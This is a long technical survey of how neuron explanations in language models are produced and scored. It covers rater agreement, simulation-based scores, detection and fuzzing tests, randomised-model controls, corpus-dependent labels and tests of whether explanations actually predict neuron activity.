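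Later work changed other settings of the method. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes IoU for separate ranges of activation instead of everything above one cut-off. Mu and Andreas kept only the ten best candidate formulas at each step of their search, so they could miss the best formula overall. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) offers a search that is guaranteed to find it. Either change to the method can alter how well a neuron seems to fit its explanation, even though the neuron stays the same.

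### When a longer rule is a discovery

Mu and Andreas found the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three things have vertical rails, but the annotations had no concept for these, so the formula looks like an arbitrary list. Such a list can describe a single concept that the explainer had no word for, or it can merely reflect what happened to be in the sample.

The test suggested earlier for rejected neurons, predicting activations on fresh text, can show whether an addition to a rule captures a real theme or only fits the original snippets by chance. For the neuron whose music rule fits 15 of 20 snippets, the other five contain the words "harbour", "Tuesday", "invoice", "copper" and "Belgium". Adding these words to the rule makes it fit all 20. On 100 fresh snippets, the music part should still cover about 75. If the five words were accidents, they will cover almost nothing new,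 and the long rule will do about as well as the short one. If harbours are a real second theme, "harbour" will still cover about 5 of the 100 snippets and belongs in the rule.

If the fresh text contained only passages that activate the neuron, the best rule would be "any text". When other passages are mixed in, each unnecessary addition to the rule produces false alarms, so limiting the rule's length in advance is less necessary.

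Testing on fresh text also corrects for the number of rules the explainer tried. An evaluator might choose among three rules, each with a true fit of 75%. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 16 of 20 is $1 - 0.585^3 \approx 0.80$, about double the chance for one rule. Real rules overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but a program that searches thousands of formulas has far more than three chances to reach 16.

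Mu and Andreas tested some predictions on new inputs. One unit that contributed to the classification "swimming hole" had the explanation "water that isn't blue", and when they made the water in a picture blue, the classifier changed its answer to "grotto". This is good evidence for a formula with a NOT in it, though they chose the examples rather than testing a random sample of units.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for accepting a list of unrelated items as an explanation. It studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Earlier researchers had looked for one subject area per expert and mostly failed to find it. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted each expert's selection and grouped similar features. A single subject area would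 put all 20 in one group, and random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 groups. In the model gpt-oss-20b, they fell into 11.3 groups on average. A language model given explanations built from these features predicted the router's choices with a score of 0.49, against 0.30 for explanations based on which tokens go to which expert. The unrelated items therefore carried information about the router, although a score of 0.49 leaves much of its behaviour unexplained. Neurons might well be similar, but these results are about experts.

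Tests on a wide range of inputs cost more than a glance at top examples, especially with human raters, but they can be affordable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the estimated cost of a large human study of vision neurons from $108,000 to $720. Part of the saving came from importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often and then corrects the average for the uneven sampling.

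### How often raters agree

Raw agreement between two judges is hard to interpret, because judges who each pass 35% of neurons at random will agree on about 55% of them. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

where $A$ is the observed agreement and $E$ the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

A difference in thresholds limits how high kappa can be. Suppose the strict evaluator of 2022, who passed 20% of neurons as interpretable, and a lenient one who passed 40% had judged the same ordinary neurons. At best, the lenient evaluator would have passed every neuron the strict one did. They would then agree on 80% of neurons, with 56% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.55. Their kappa could be no higher even if they ranked every neuron in the same order.

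Sampling also lowers kappa. In the invented model from the table, two flawless judges who each draw their own 20 snippets and use a bar of 16 would agree on 75% of neurons, for a kappa of 0.49. Removing the neurons with true fits of 75% and 85%, and keeping only the clear cases at 65% and 95%, would raise the same judges' kappa to 0.78. This matters for figures such as the 0.83 in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which measures agreement between a language model and a classifier based on three thresholds, but only on features that passed all three or failed all three.

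Agreement figures for people who label raw language-model neurons are hard to find. The closest recent figures are for sparse autoencoder features, and they show fairly high agreement. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features and gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 37 (kappa = 0.83). In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), two graduate students sorted 500 features into categories such as semantic and syntactic, and agreed on 86%.

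These results probably overstate how well people would agree on neurons. Researchers build such features to be more readable than neurons, and the first pair of raters judged explanations that a system had already written, which is easier than finding one in two minutes. Agreement also falls on harder questions. The same pair reached a kappa of only 0.58 when labelling relations. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), annotators reached a kappa of 0.8 on description quality, but 0.46 on whether a proposed experiment fully tests the hypothesis behind it.

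The number of categories also affects how often labellers agree. Oh and colleagues had language models sort neurons into about two dozen classes, and a second model agreed with the first on 76% of a sample. Merging the classes into four families raised agreement to 92%. The class closest to "uninterpretable", for neurons with an opaque trigger, contained about 29% of all neurons, and some of the disagreement was about which neurons belonged in it.

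Agreement between raters can also be no better than chance. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a kappa of about zero among nine raters who evaluated explanations of an image-generating network. Their ratings were within one point of each other 78% of the time, and the paper attributes the low kappa to raters with different expertise using the scale differently. That may be right, but ratings unrelated to the explanations could produce the same pattern if most of them fell in a narrow range.

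Comparisons seem to vary less between raters than absolute rates do, as they did in 2022. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged whether each feature was interpretable, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing which of two kinds of autoencoder it came from. For features from Gemma-7B, the labels differed between raters by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), but the raters' estimates of the difference between the two kinds of autoencoder did not (p = 0.76). For Pythia-2.8B the pattern was, if anything, the reverse (p = 0.13 and 0.05 respectively), so this is only modest support.

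When raters disagree, the rule for combining their verdicts is another threshold. The study of circuit explanations deliberately used the lower of the two scores as a stricter standard. If the 2022 evaluators had judged the same ordinary neurons, the share approved would have been at most 20% if both the strict evaluator and a lenient one had to approve, and at least 40% if approval from either was enough.

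## How automated scoring methods judge the same neurons

People take minutes to judge each neuron, and they apply different thresholds for calling one interpretable. An automated method follows the same procedure for every neuron and is practical to run on a whole model, but its designers still have to choose the test texts, the model that reads the explanation and the formula for the score.

### Explaining, simulating and scoring

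OpenAI's 2023 method has three steps. An explainer, GPT-4, reads texts annotated with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on. A simulator, also GPT-4, reads only that description and some new texts, and predicts the activation at each token. A formula then compares the predictions with the real activations.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first step. OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest single activations. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, adding more excerpts made no significant difference and adding weaker activations lowered the score. These findings are of limited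 use because the main score depended mostly on strongly activating texts, so a better account of the weak activations was unlikely to raise it.

The simulator gives a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and its prediction is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. If it puts 70% on 9 and 30% on 5, the prediction is 7.8. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat a_t$, over all tokens of all test texts together:

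$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "She tuned the violin slowly" are (0, 1, 0, 9, 0). From the explanation "musical instruments" the simulator predicts (0, 0, 0, 10, 0), and from "words about music" it predicts (0, 5, 0, 5, 0). All three lists average 2. The first explanation scores $70/\sqrt{62 \times 80} \approx 0.99$. The second scores $30/\sqrt{62 \times 30} \approx 0.70$, which is lower because the simulator predicts 5 for "tuned" when the actual activation is 1. Halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, since correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

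OpenAI also tried a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's output shifts. Atkinson and Feucht explain that this took too much computation for routine use. OpenAI found the correlation a reasonable proxy.

### Low scores, and what they were measuring

OpenAI scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's average score as 0.151. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variation in a neuron's activations, and one of 0.15 for about 2%. OpenAI considered most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand.

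One in 300 is far below the 35% of ordinary neurons that passed the two-minute inspection in 2022, but neither figure can be used to check the other, because the models differed and the tests differed even more. The 2022 evaluators had to find a rule that covered most of a neuron's strong firings, while a simulator has to predict how the activation varies over every token of the test texts.

Lee and colleagues used both human ratings and simulation to judge explanations of neurons with an OpenAI score above 0.35. Five of the authors looked at the neurons' activations and rated GPT-4's explanations 4.4 out of 5 on average. Explanations written in the same way for neurons from this group averaged only 0.23 in simulation. An explanation can therefore seem good to a person looking at the highlighted tokens and still predict the activations poorly.

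That average of 0.23 is also surprisingly low for neurons that had all previously scored above 0.35. Part of the drop comes from the simulator. Lee and colleagues had to use a GPT-3.5 model, with which random neurons averaged 0.121 instead of 0.151. But the same proportional drop would have left the selected neurons averaging 0.28 or higher. The rest is probably regression to the mean, since some neurons had scored above 0.35 because of a lucky explanation or easy test texts.

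Low scores could come from a weak method or from units that have no short description. One OpenAI experiment suggests that the units are a large part of the cause. It searched for directions in a layer's activations that GPT-4 could explain well. In layer 10 these directions had an average score of 0.718, as Atkinson and Feucht report, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The method can evidently produce high scores for some units, but the comparison favours the directions because the search optimised the same score that it reports.

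### The choice of test texts

OpenAI's main score uses ten texts per neuron, five with strong activations and five random ones. Because of this mix, an explanation can score well without predicting how the neuron's activation varies within a text.

Suppose a neuron's activations are (6, 2, 7, 3, 7) in one five-token text and all zero in another, and the simulator predicts 5 for every token in the first text and 0 for every token in the second. Within the first text, the predictions are constant, so they don't show which tokens activate the neuron most. Across both texts, the correlation between predictions and activations is $\sqrt{62.5/84.5} \approx 0.86$, which would place the neuron among OpenAI's best-explained ones.

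Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two sources of a mixed score:

$$r = r_b\sqrt{B\hat B} + r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between real and predicted activations within texts, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' average real and predicted activations. $B$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. In the example $r_w = 0$, $r_b = \hat B = 1$ and $B \approx 0.74$, so the whole score of $\sqrt{0.74} \approx 0.86$ comes from the difference between the two texts.

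This problem affected an early comparison of neurons with learned features. In 2023, researchers applied OpenAI's protocol to Pythia-70M, a small open model, with GPT-4 as explainer and GPT-3.5 as simulator. They scored between 40 and 150 units of each kind. In an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, features learned by a simple sparse autoencoder scored clearly higher than the neurons. In the residual stream, the learned features scored higher than the plain coordinates on top texts alone and on random texts alone, but no higher on a mixture of the two. Some coordinates had high activations throughout whole texts, such as those full of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values" was enough to tell those texts from random ones, which raised the coordinates' scores on the mixture.

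Chen used 400 neurons from OpenAI's own data to measure how high a method can score just by telling active texts from quiet ones. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity on the five top texts and none elsewhere scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, and it uses information that GPT-4 lacked about which texts were the top ones, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4 learned nothing from the explanations. But it does mean that a method can score about 0.2 just by separating active texts from quiet ones. Even perfect knowledge of each text's average activity would score only 0.288 on the average neuron, so a score of 0.8 normally requires correct predictions within texts too.

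Using only random texts avoids this problem but can miss a neuron's strong activations. If a neuron is strongly active on one token in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that five random excerpts, totalling 320 tokens, will contain no strong activation. The score then depends entirely on weak activity or noise. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) make a similar objection to tests that only check whether a rare feature fired, because a random sample will usually contain no positive case.

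Random texts are also a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. If none of the five random texts mentions music, "words about music" will score as well on them as "musical instruments". The research group EleutherAI warns that simulation and the later tests that need less compute are biased toward recall, meaning they mainly check whether an explanation covers the unit's firings. Texts that nearly fit the explanation are a harder test. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* describes a way to find such texts by similarity, but applies it to autoencoder features, not neurons.

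### Detection, fuzzing and sort evaluation

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced two tests that need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a text, and judges whether the text contains a token that activates the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the explanation. The explanation "texts about music" could score well in detection for a neuron that fires only on instruments, but it would score worse in fuzzing if words such as "melody" were marked in the false examples.

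Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on activating examples and the accuracy on non-activating examples. Guessing gives 0.5, even when the two groups differ in size. A judge who sees 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts and answers "yes" to all 25 is right 80% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Both tests need a definition of "active". Most autoencoder features are exactly zero at most tokens. Neurons with smooth activation functions such as GELU have small non-zero values almost everywhere, so the researcher has to pick a cut-off. Neither test measures how strongly the unit fires above the cut-off.

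Fuzzing can also reveal the correct answer through the position and number of the marked tokens. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 autoencoder features of GPT-2 small. The activating examples were 17-token windows cut around the strongest activation, which put the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, and part of that reconstruction is uncertain, but a rule that doesn't depend on that part and uses only the number of marks still reached 0.969. The language models may not have used these cues, since they rarely followed the ninth-token cue in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer.

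Sort evaluation scores units without using explanations. A judge sees activating texts from different units and has to work out which texts belong to which unit. This is useful for neurons that track something hard to name, such as the entropy unit described earlier, because the judge only has to notice that the texts belong together. However, a neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests could easily score well if the other unit in the comparison fires on recipes, since both themes are easy to tell from recipes. A high score therefore means that a unit's texts are distinctive, but they may not share a single theme.

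In this test, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons matched transcoder features only on strong activations. For explanation-based tests, they cite Paulo and colleagues, who found learned features more interpretable than individual neurons.

### What stronger explainers and more attempts gained

In 2023, OpenAI reported three ways to raise the scores. The first was to change the activation function of the model under study. The second was to have GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, then revise the explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. The third was to use a more capable model to write the explanations, although even GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans.

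Lee and colleagues compared OpenAI's format, a long list of tokens and activations, with a simpler one, the plain text followed by a list of its strongly activating tokens. On random neurons, the simpler format raised GPT-3.5's average score from 0.096 to 0.125, slightly above GPT-4's average with the original format. With GPT-4 as explainer, the two formats did not differ significantly. Even the higher averages were close to 0.12, so neither the simpler format nor the better explainer made most neurons explicable.

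Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce achieved much higher scores a year later. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 per neuron. Their explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions of each neuron's positive activations and 25 of its negative ones, and they kept the description from each set that best predicted activations on other texts.

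One neuron in the last layer shows why it helps to generate several descriptions. The texts that activate it most are in several languages and have no obvious subject in common. Five candidate descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the weak ones mention technical terms, official documentation or stability. A researcher who generated only one description would most likely have labelled this neuron uninterpretable.

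The best of 25 descriptions could also score well by chance, as could the best of many rules that an evaluator tries on the same snippets. Choi and colleagues checked this for 100 random neurons by scoring the chosen descriptions on a further set of texts, and the average score differed by only 0.04. Additional attempts brought steadily smaller gains. After the team trained the explainer on its own best descriptions, 50 attempts did as well as about 150 from the untrained version. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the descriptions more alike.

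For comparison, one author, the best of four people in a trial, wrote descriptions for 100 random neurons. The author spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise after seeing the score, making three attempts on average. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. This is a clear advance on 2023, when GPT-4 did worse than humans, but the automated method also used about eight times as many attempts as the author.

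| Explanations | Simulator | Model studied | Average score on random neurons | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, original format | GPT-3.5 | GPT-2 XL | 0.096 | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, simpler format | GPT-3.5 | GPT-2 XL | 0.125 | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-4, original format | GPT-3.5 | GPT-2 XL | 0.121 | Lee and colleagues |
| Human expert | Llama 70B, not fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | Choi and colleagues |
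| Best of 25, automated | Llama 70B, not fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | Choi and colleagues |
| Human expert | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | Choi and colleagues |
| Best of 25, automated | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | Choi and colleagues |

The rows for Llama show how much the score depends on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues replaced their fine-tuned simulator with an ordinary prompted model, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38 for the same neurons and descriptions. The fine-tuned simulator may be better at working out what a description implies, or it may have learned associations between descriptions and activations that no human reader would share. Choi and colleagues mention the second possibility as a limitation.

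Several differences could explain the remaining gap between 0.38 and OpenAI's 0.15. Choi and colleagues used a different model, gave the explainer more attempts, and described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They also tested on 20 top texts and 5 random ones, while OpenAI used 5 of each. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the gap doesn't show that neurons in Llama are more interpretable than neurons in GPT-2.

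The distribution of scores has two peaks in layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31 of Llama, so these layers seem to contain one group of neurons that the descriptions fit well and another that they don't. A yes-or-no label makes more sense there than in a layer with a single broad peak, because moving the threshold within the gap between the peaks reclassifies few neurons. But even for the well-described group, the test relied mainly on strong activations. Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

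### Neurons as a baseline for learned features

Researchers who develop sparse autoencoders and transcoders often compare them with neurons, and neurons usually do worse. But Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) showed that thresholded neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

Thresholding can make a neuron look monosemantic by hiding from the judge the weaker activations that contradict its label. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each sign of a gated neuron as its own unit, which gives 20,480 units per layer in Gemma 3 4B. At each token they keep only the few dozen strongest units and set the rest to zero. When they keep 64, the average unit is active on about 0.3% of tokens. For the invented instrument neuron, a suitable threshold would remove the contract dates and closing brackets and leave a unit whose remaining activations are 95% instruments.

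Whether this is fair depends on what the discarded activations do. On Gemma 3 4B, deleting them badly damaged the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, after which the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. So the strong activations seem to carry most of what matters for the model's predictions, if something compensates for losing the others.

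The benchmarks also differ. One, sparse probing, tests whether a few units are enough to recognise a concept, such as a topic or a grammatical category. Thresholded neurons matched or exceeded transcoders on this test in all eight of Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparisons. But a unit that helps recognise a concept may also respond to other things. When they tested 1,500 two-word phrases, neurons separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 where chance is 0.5. Yet the text that activated each selected unit most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in almost none for neurons.

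Much of the apparent conflict between sparse probing and explanation tests arises because a neuron can help to detect a phrase while responding mainly to something else. Such a neuron succeeds in sparse probing but fails an explanation test. Thresholding alone probably doesn't remove the difference. In the 2023 comparison on Pythia-70M, adding a threshold to neurons raised their explanation scores slightly at most. Shabalin and Piotrowski also present their results as explaining the gap in these scores, and don't claim to have closed it.

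### Controls for an explanation score

A high score means that a description predicts a unit's activations, but the unit may not have acquired this behaviour through training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by scoring untrained models.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using each trained model and several randomised versions of it. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance. In another they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. A third was the model before its first training step. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh random vectors in place of its tokens, so no token looked the same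 twice. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the curves for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the negative control stayed near chance. The control's low score makes it unlikely that leaked cues alone produced the high scores elsewhere. More plausibly, random layers still preserve information about which token they received. An autoencoder can then find features that fire on one particular word, which are easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this in the range of tokens that activated each feature. The range widened in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but not in those of randomised models.

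Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that explanation scores distinguish trained from random models with one layer, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between the two in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing transformers, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They argue that language differs from chess because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful before any network has processed it. They recommend treating the scores as useful but insufficient evidence and routinely including random models for comparison.

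These experiments tested autoencoder features, so they don't show how neurons in a random model would score. The concern still applies to neurons that fire on a single word, whose high scores reveal little about what the model has learned. Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons in GPT-2 XL are mostly in early layers, close to the input tokens, which may be relevant here.

A control that takes less work tests whether the explanation contributes to the score by giving each unit another unit's explanation. Chen did this for 49 autoencoder features, using windows of ordinary text cut at random positions so that the position of the peak gave no clue. A commercial model called Jev averaged 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

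## What closer study does to neurons labelled interpretable

A neuron can seem interpretable on a quick inspection, or have an explanation with a high automated score, and still respond to much that the explanation leaves out. Researchers may find the mismatch when they switch to another corpus, test words that the explanation covers but the original examples lacked, or look at weaker activations.

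### A new corpus can bring a new pattern

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences from one source that activated it most strongly.

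On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to questions about what a song means. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who used only one source would have found a clear theme, but the label would have been different for each source.

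To find out how common this is, two annotators judged whether the sentences in each set of ten shared a pattern. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether a neuron had selected them. Some sets were instead selected using random directions, which are random weighted combinations of the 768 numbers, and others were random sentences.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
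| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that the neuron itself represents it. Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. However, the standard was lower than in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, since three matching sentences out of ten were enough for a pattern. The average was 6.8 matches, so many of these neurons would have failed the 80% rule.

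Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar vectors, and each source occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and what they have in common has little to do with the direction itself. In text from another source, the sentences furthest along the same direction would share something else.

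They tested this by measuring how much the similarities among a direction's top sentences overlapped with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the theory, but both overlaps are small, so there may be other causes. One is variation among the annotators, who found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

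The strength of the activations also differed between sources. In 62% of comparisons between two sources, all of the top ten sentences from one source activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. So switching to another corpus often means looking at weaker activations. Pooling the sources would give a label that is right about the strongest activations overall, but sentences from the sources with weaker activations might never make the top ten.

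Some patterns did hold in all four sources. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's activation increased, against about 1.7% expected by chance. The trend held in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce. The words were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "she", which a person looking for a theme in ten sentences would hardly notice.

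These "neurons" are entries in BERT's final sentence vector and don't come directly out of an activation function. They therefore lack the privileged basis that MLP neurons have, which makes it less surprising that random directions did equally well. MLP neurons may be more consistent across corpora, but the experiment is a good reason to check a label on more than one kind of text.

### Testing the words an explanation covers

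An explanation can also be too broad, because top examples never include text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for such cases among OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They counted about 1,700 explanations with a score of at least 0.8 (OpenAI reported just over 1,000) and randomly sampled 300.

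Their observational test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything it covers and on nothing else. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that it covers and wrote a sentence around each. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered it. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. They then calculated

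$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{covered inputs that activate the neuron}}{\text{all covered inputs}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{covered inputs that activate the neuron}}{\text{all inputs that activate the neuron}}$$

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The neurons did not fire on 36% of the inputs that fit their explanations, and half of the inputs they did fire on did not fit. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. One labelled "color-related words" fired on "violet" and "pink" but not "magenta".

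OpenAI's score could miss such errors because it used only five random texts per neuron. Huang and colleagues point out that a word the explanation wrongly covers will rarely appear in so few texts. If one text in 1,000 contains the word, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%. Higher OpenAI scores did not go with better precision and recall in the sample (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

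The test counted any activation above zero as firing, which made it lenient on precision and strict on recall. A neuron could pass on "magenta" with an activation far below its level on "pink". Even so, the average neuron failed on more than a third of the inputs its explanation covered. For recall, a barely positive activation on an unrelated word counted against the explanation.

Recall also depends on how the researchers built the test set. If 13 of the 20 covered words activate a neuron and the test adds 13 unrelated inputs that also activate it, recall is 0.50. With 39 such inputs, recall would be 0.25 for the same neuron and explanation. The recall of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half of these neurons' activations in ordinary text are unexplained.

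A neuron may still be interpretable when its explanation fails. One neuron with the explanation "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on "1959" but not on "2003". That explanation is wrong, but "years in the twentieth century" might be right. Vague wording also causes some of the trouble. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain "related to", and it is hard to say what "pizza and related food items" covers.

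Closer study sometimes confirms a label by finding mistakes in the test used to check it. Bricken and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder feature for DNA sequences with a simple program that looks for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In a sample of examples at several activation levels, the two disagreed in a number of places, and the feature correctly indicated DNA in all but two. For example, the program had missed sequences that contained a space.

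### Testing whether the model uses the concept

In their second test, Huang and colleagues examined a neuron's role in the computation. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers "2024". They ran the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023, copied the neuron's activation from that run into the first one, and checked whether the answer changed to "2001", as it should if the neuron carries the year to the output.

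They grouped explanations into a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 neurons. For each concept they chose tasks that depend on it, such as naming a country's capital. They then replaced the activations of 1% of a layer's neurons, then 6%, and so on up to all of them, starting with those whose explanations for the concept scored best.

On most tasks, these neurons changed the answer no more often than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen using explanations about numbers did better than random ones, but still much worse than neurons chosen without explanations, based on whether their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs. With that second method, the top 20% of neurons in the first layer produced 80% of the whole layer's effect. So the test could detect an effect, but the explanations were a poor way to find the neurons responsible.

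A fifth of a layer in GPT-2 XL is still 1,280 neurons, and the researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer in the expected way. This counts against using labels that describe when a neuron fires to decide which neurons to edit, but it doesn't show that the labels are wrong. A neuron could fire on every year and nothing else while hundreds of others carry the same information. Changing it alone would then have little effect, as Shilov and colleagues found with their "an" neurons.

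### Ratings over the whole range of activation

Bricken and colleagues designed their human ratings to avoid the reliance on top examples. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons from a one-layer model without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation from examples in all activation intervals, together with the next tokens that the unit makes more likely, and then gave points for:

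- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the promoted next tokens fit it (0 to 3), with one more point if some didn't fit but had clearly weaker effects than those that did
- how specific it was (0 to 3)

The maximum score is 14, because a unit whose promoted tokens all fit can't earn the extra point. The authors considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this judgement very subjective. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, about two and a half per unit. The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

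This is a very large difference, but it doesn't show how many quick labels would fail. The median is 0 whenever more than half of the neurons score 0. If 35% had passed a quick test and the other 65% had scored 0, the median would still be 0. To measure how often positive labels fail, someone would have to rate the same neurons from their top examples and then over the whole range. The paper reports no such comparison. The ratings also come from one person and one small model.

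The automated tests in the same paper show why it is so hard to describe a neuron's whole range of activations. In random texts, the average neuron had a non-zero activation on 46% of tokens, against 12% for the average feature. No narrow theme occurs on nearly half of all tokens, so almost any short description of such a neuron will fail if every non-zero activation counts. The descriptions were also little help in predicting the neurons' effects. When Claude, Anthropic's language model, used them to judge which next tokens a unit would promote, it was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for features, compared with 50% for guessing.

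Shabalin and Piotrowski compared top examples with a wider range of examples on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. In each trial of their sort evaluation, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten excerpts from each of two units. In one version, these were the ten that activated each unit most. In the other, the researchers ranked all of a unit's stored excerpts by how strongly they activated it, split them into ten equal groups, and drew one excerpt from each.

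Neurons matched transcoder features on top excerpts but did noticeably worse on the wider range. If weak examples were harder to sort for any kind of unit, the features' scores would have fallen too. Each score comes from 500 trials, so its standard error is at most about 2 points, and the standard error of a difference between two independent scores is at most about 3.

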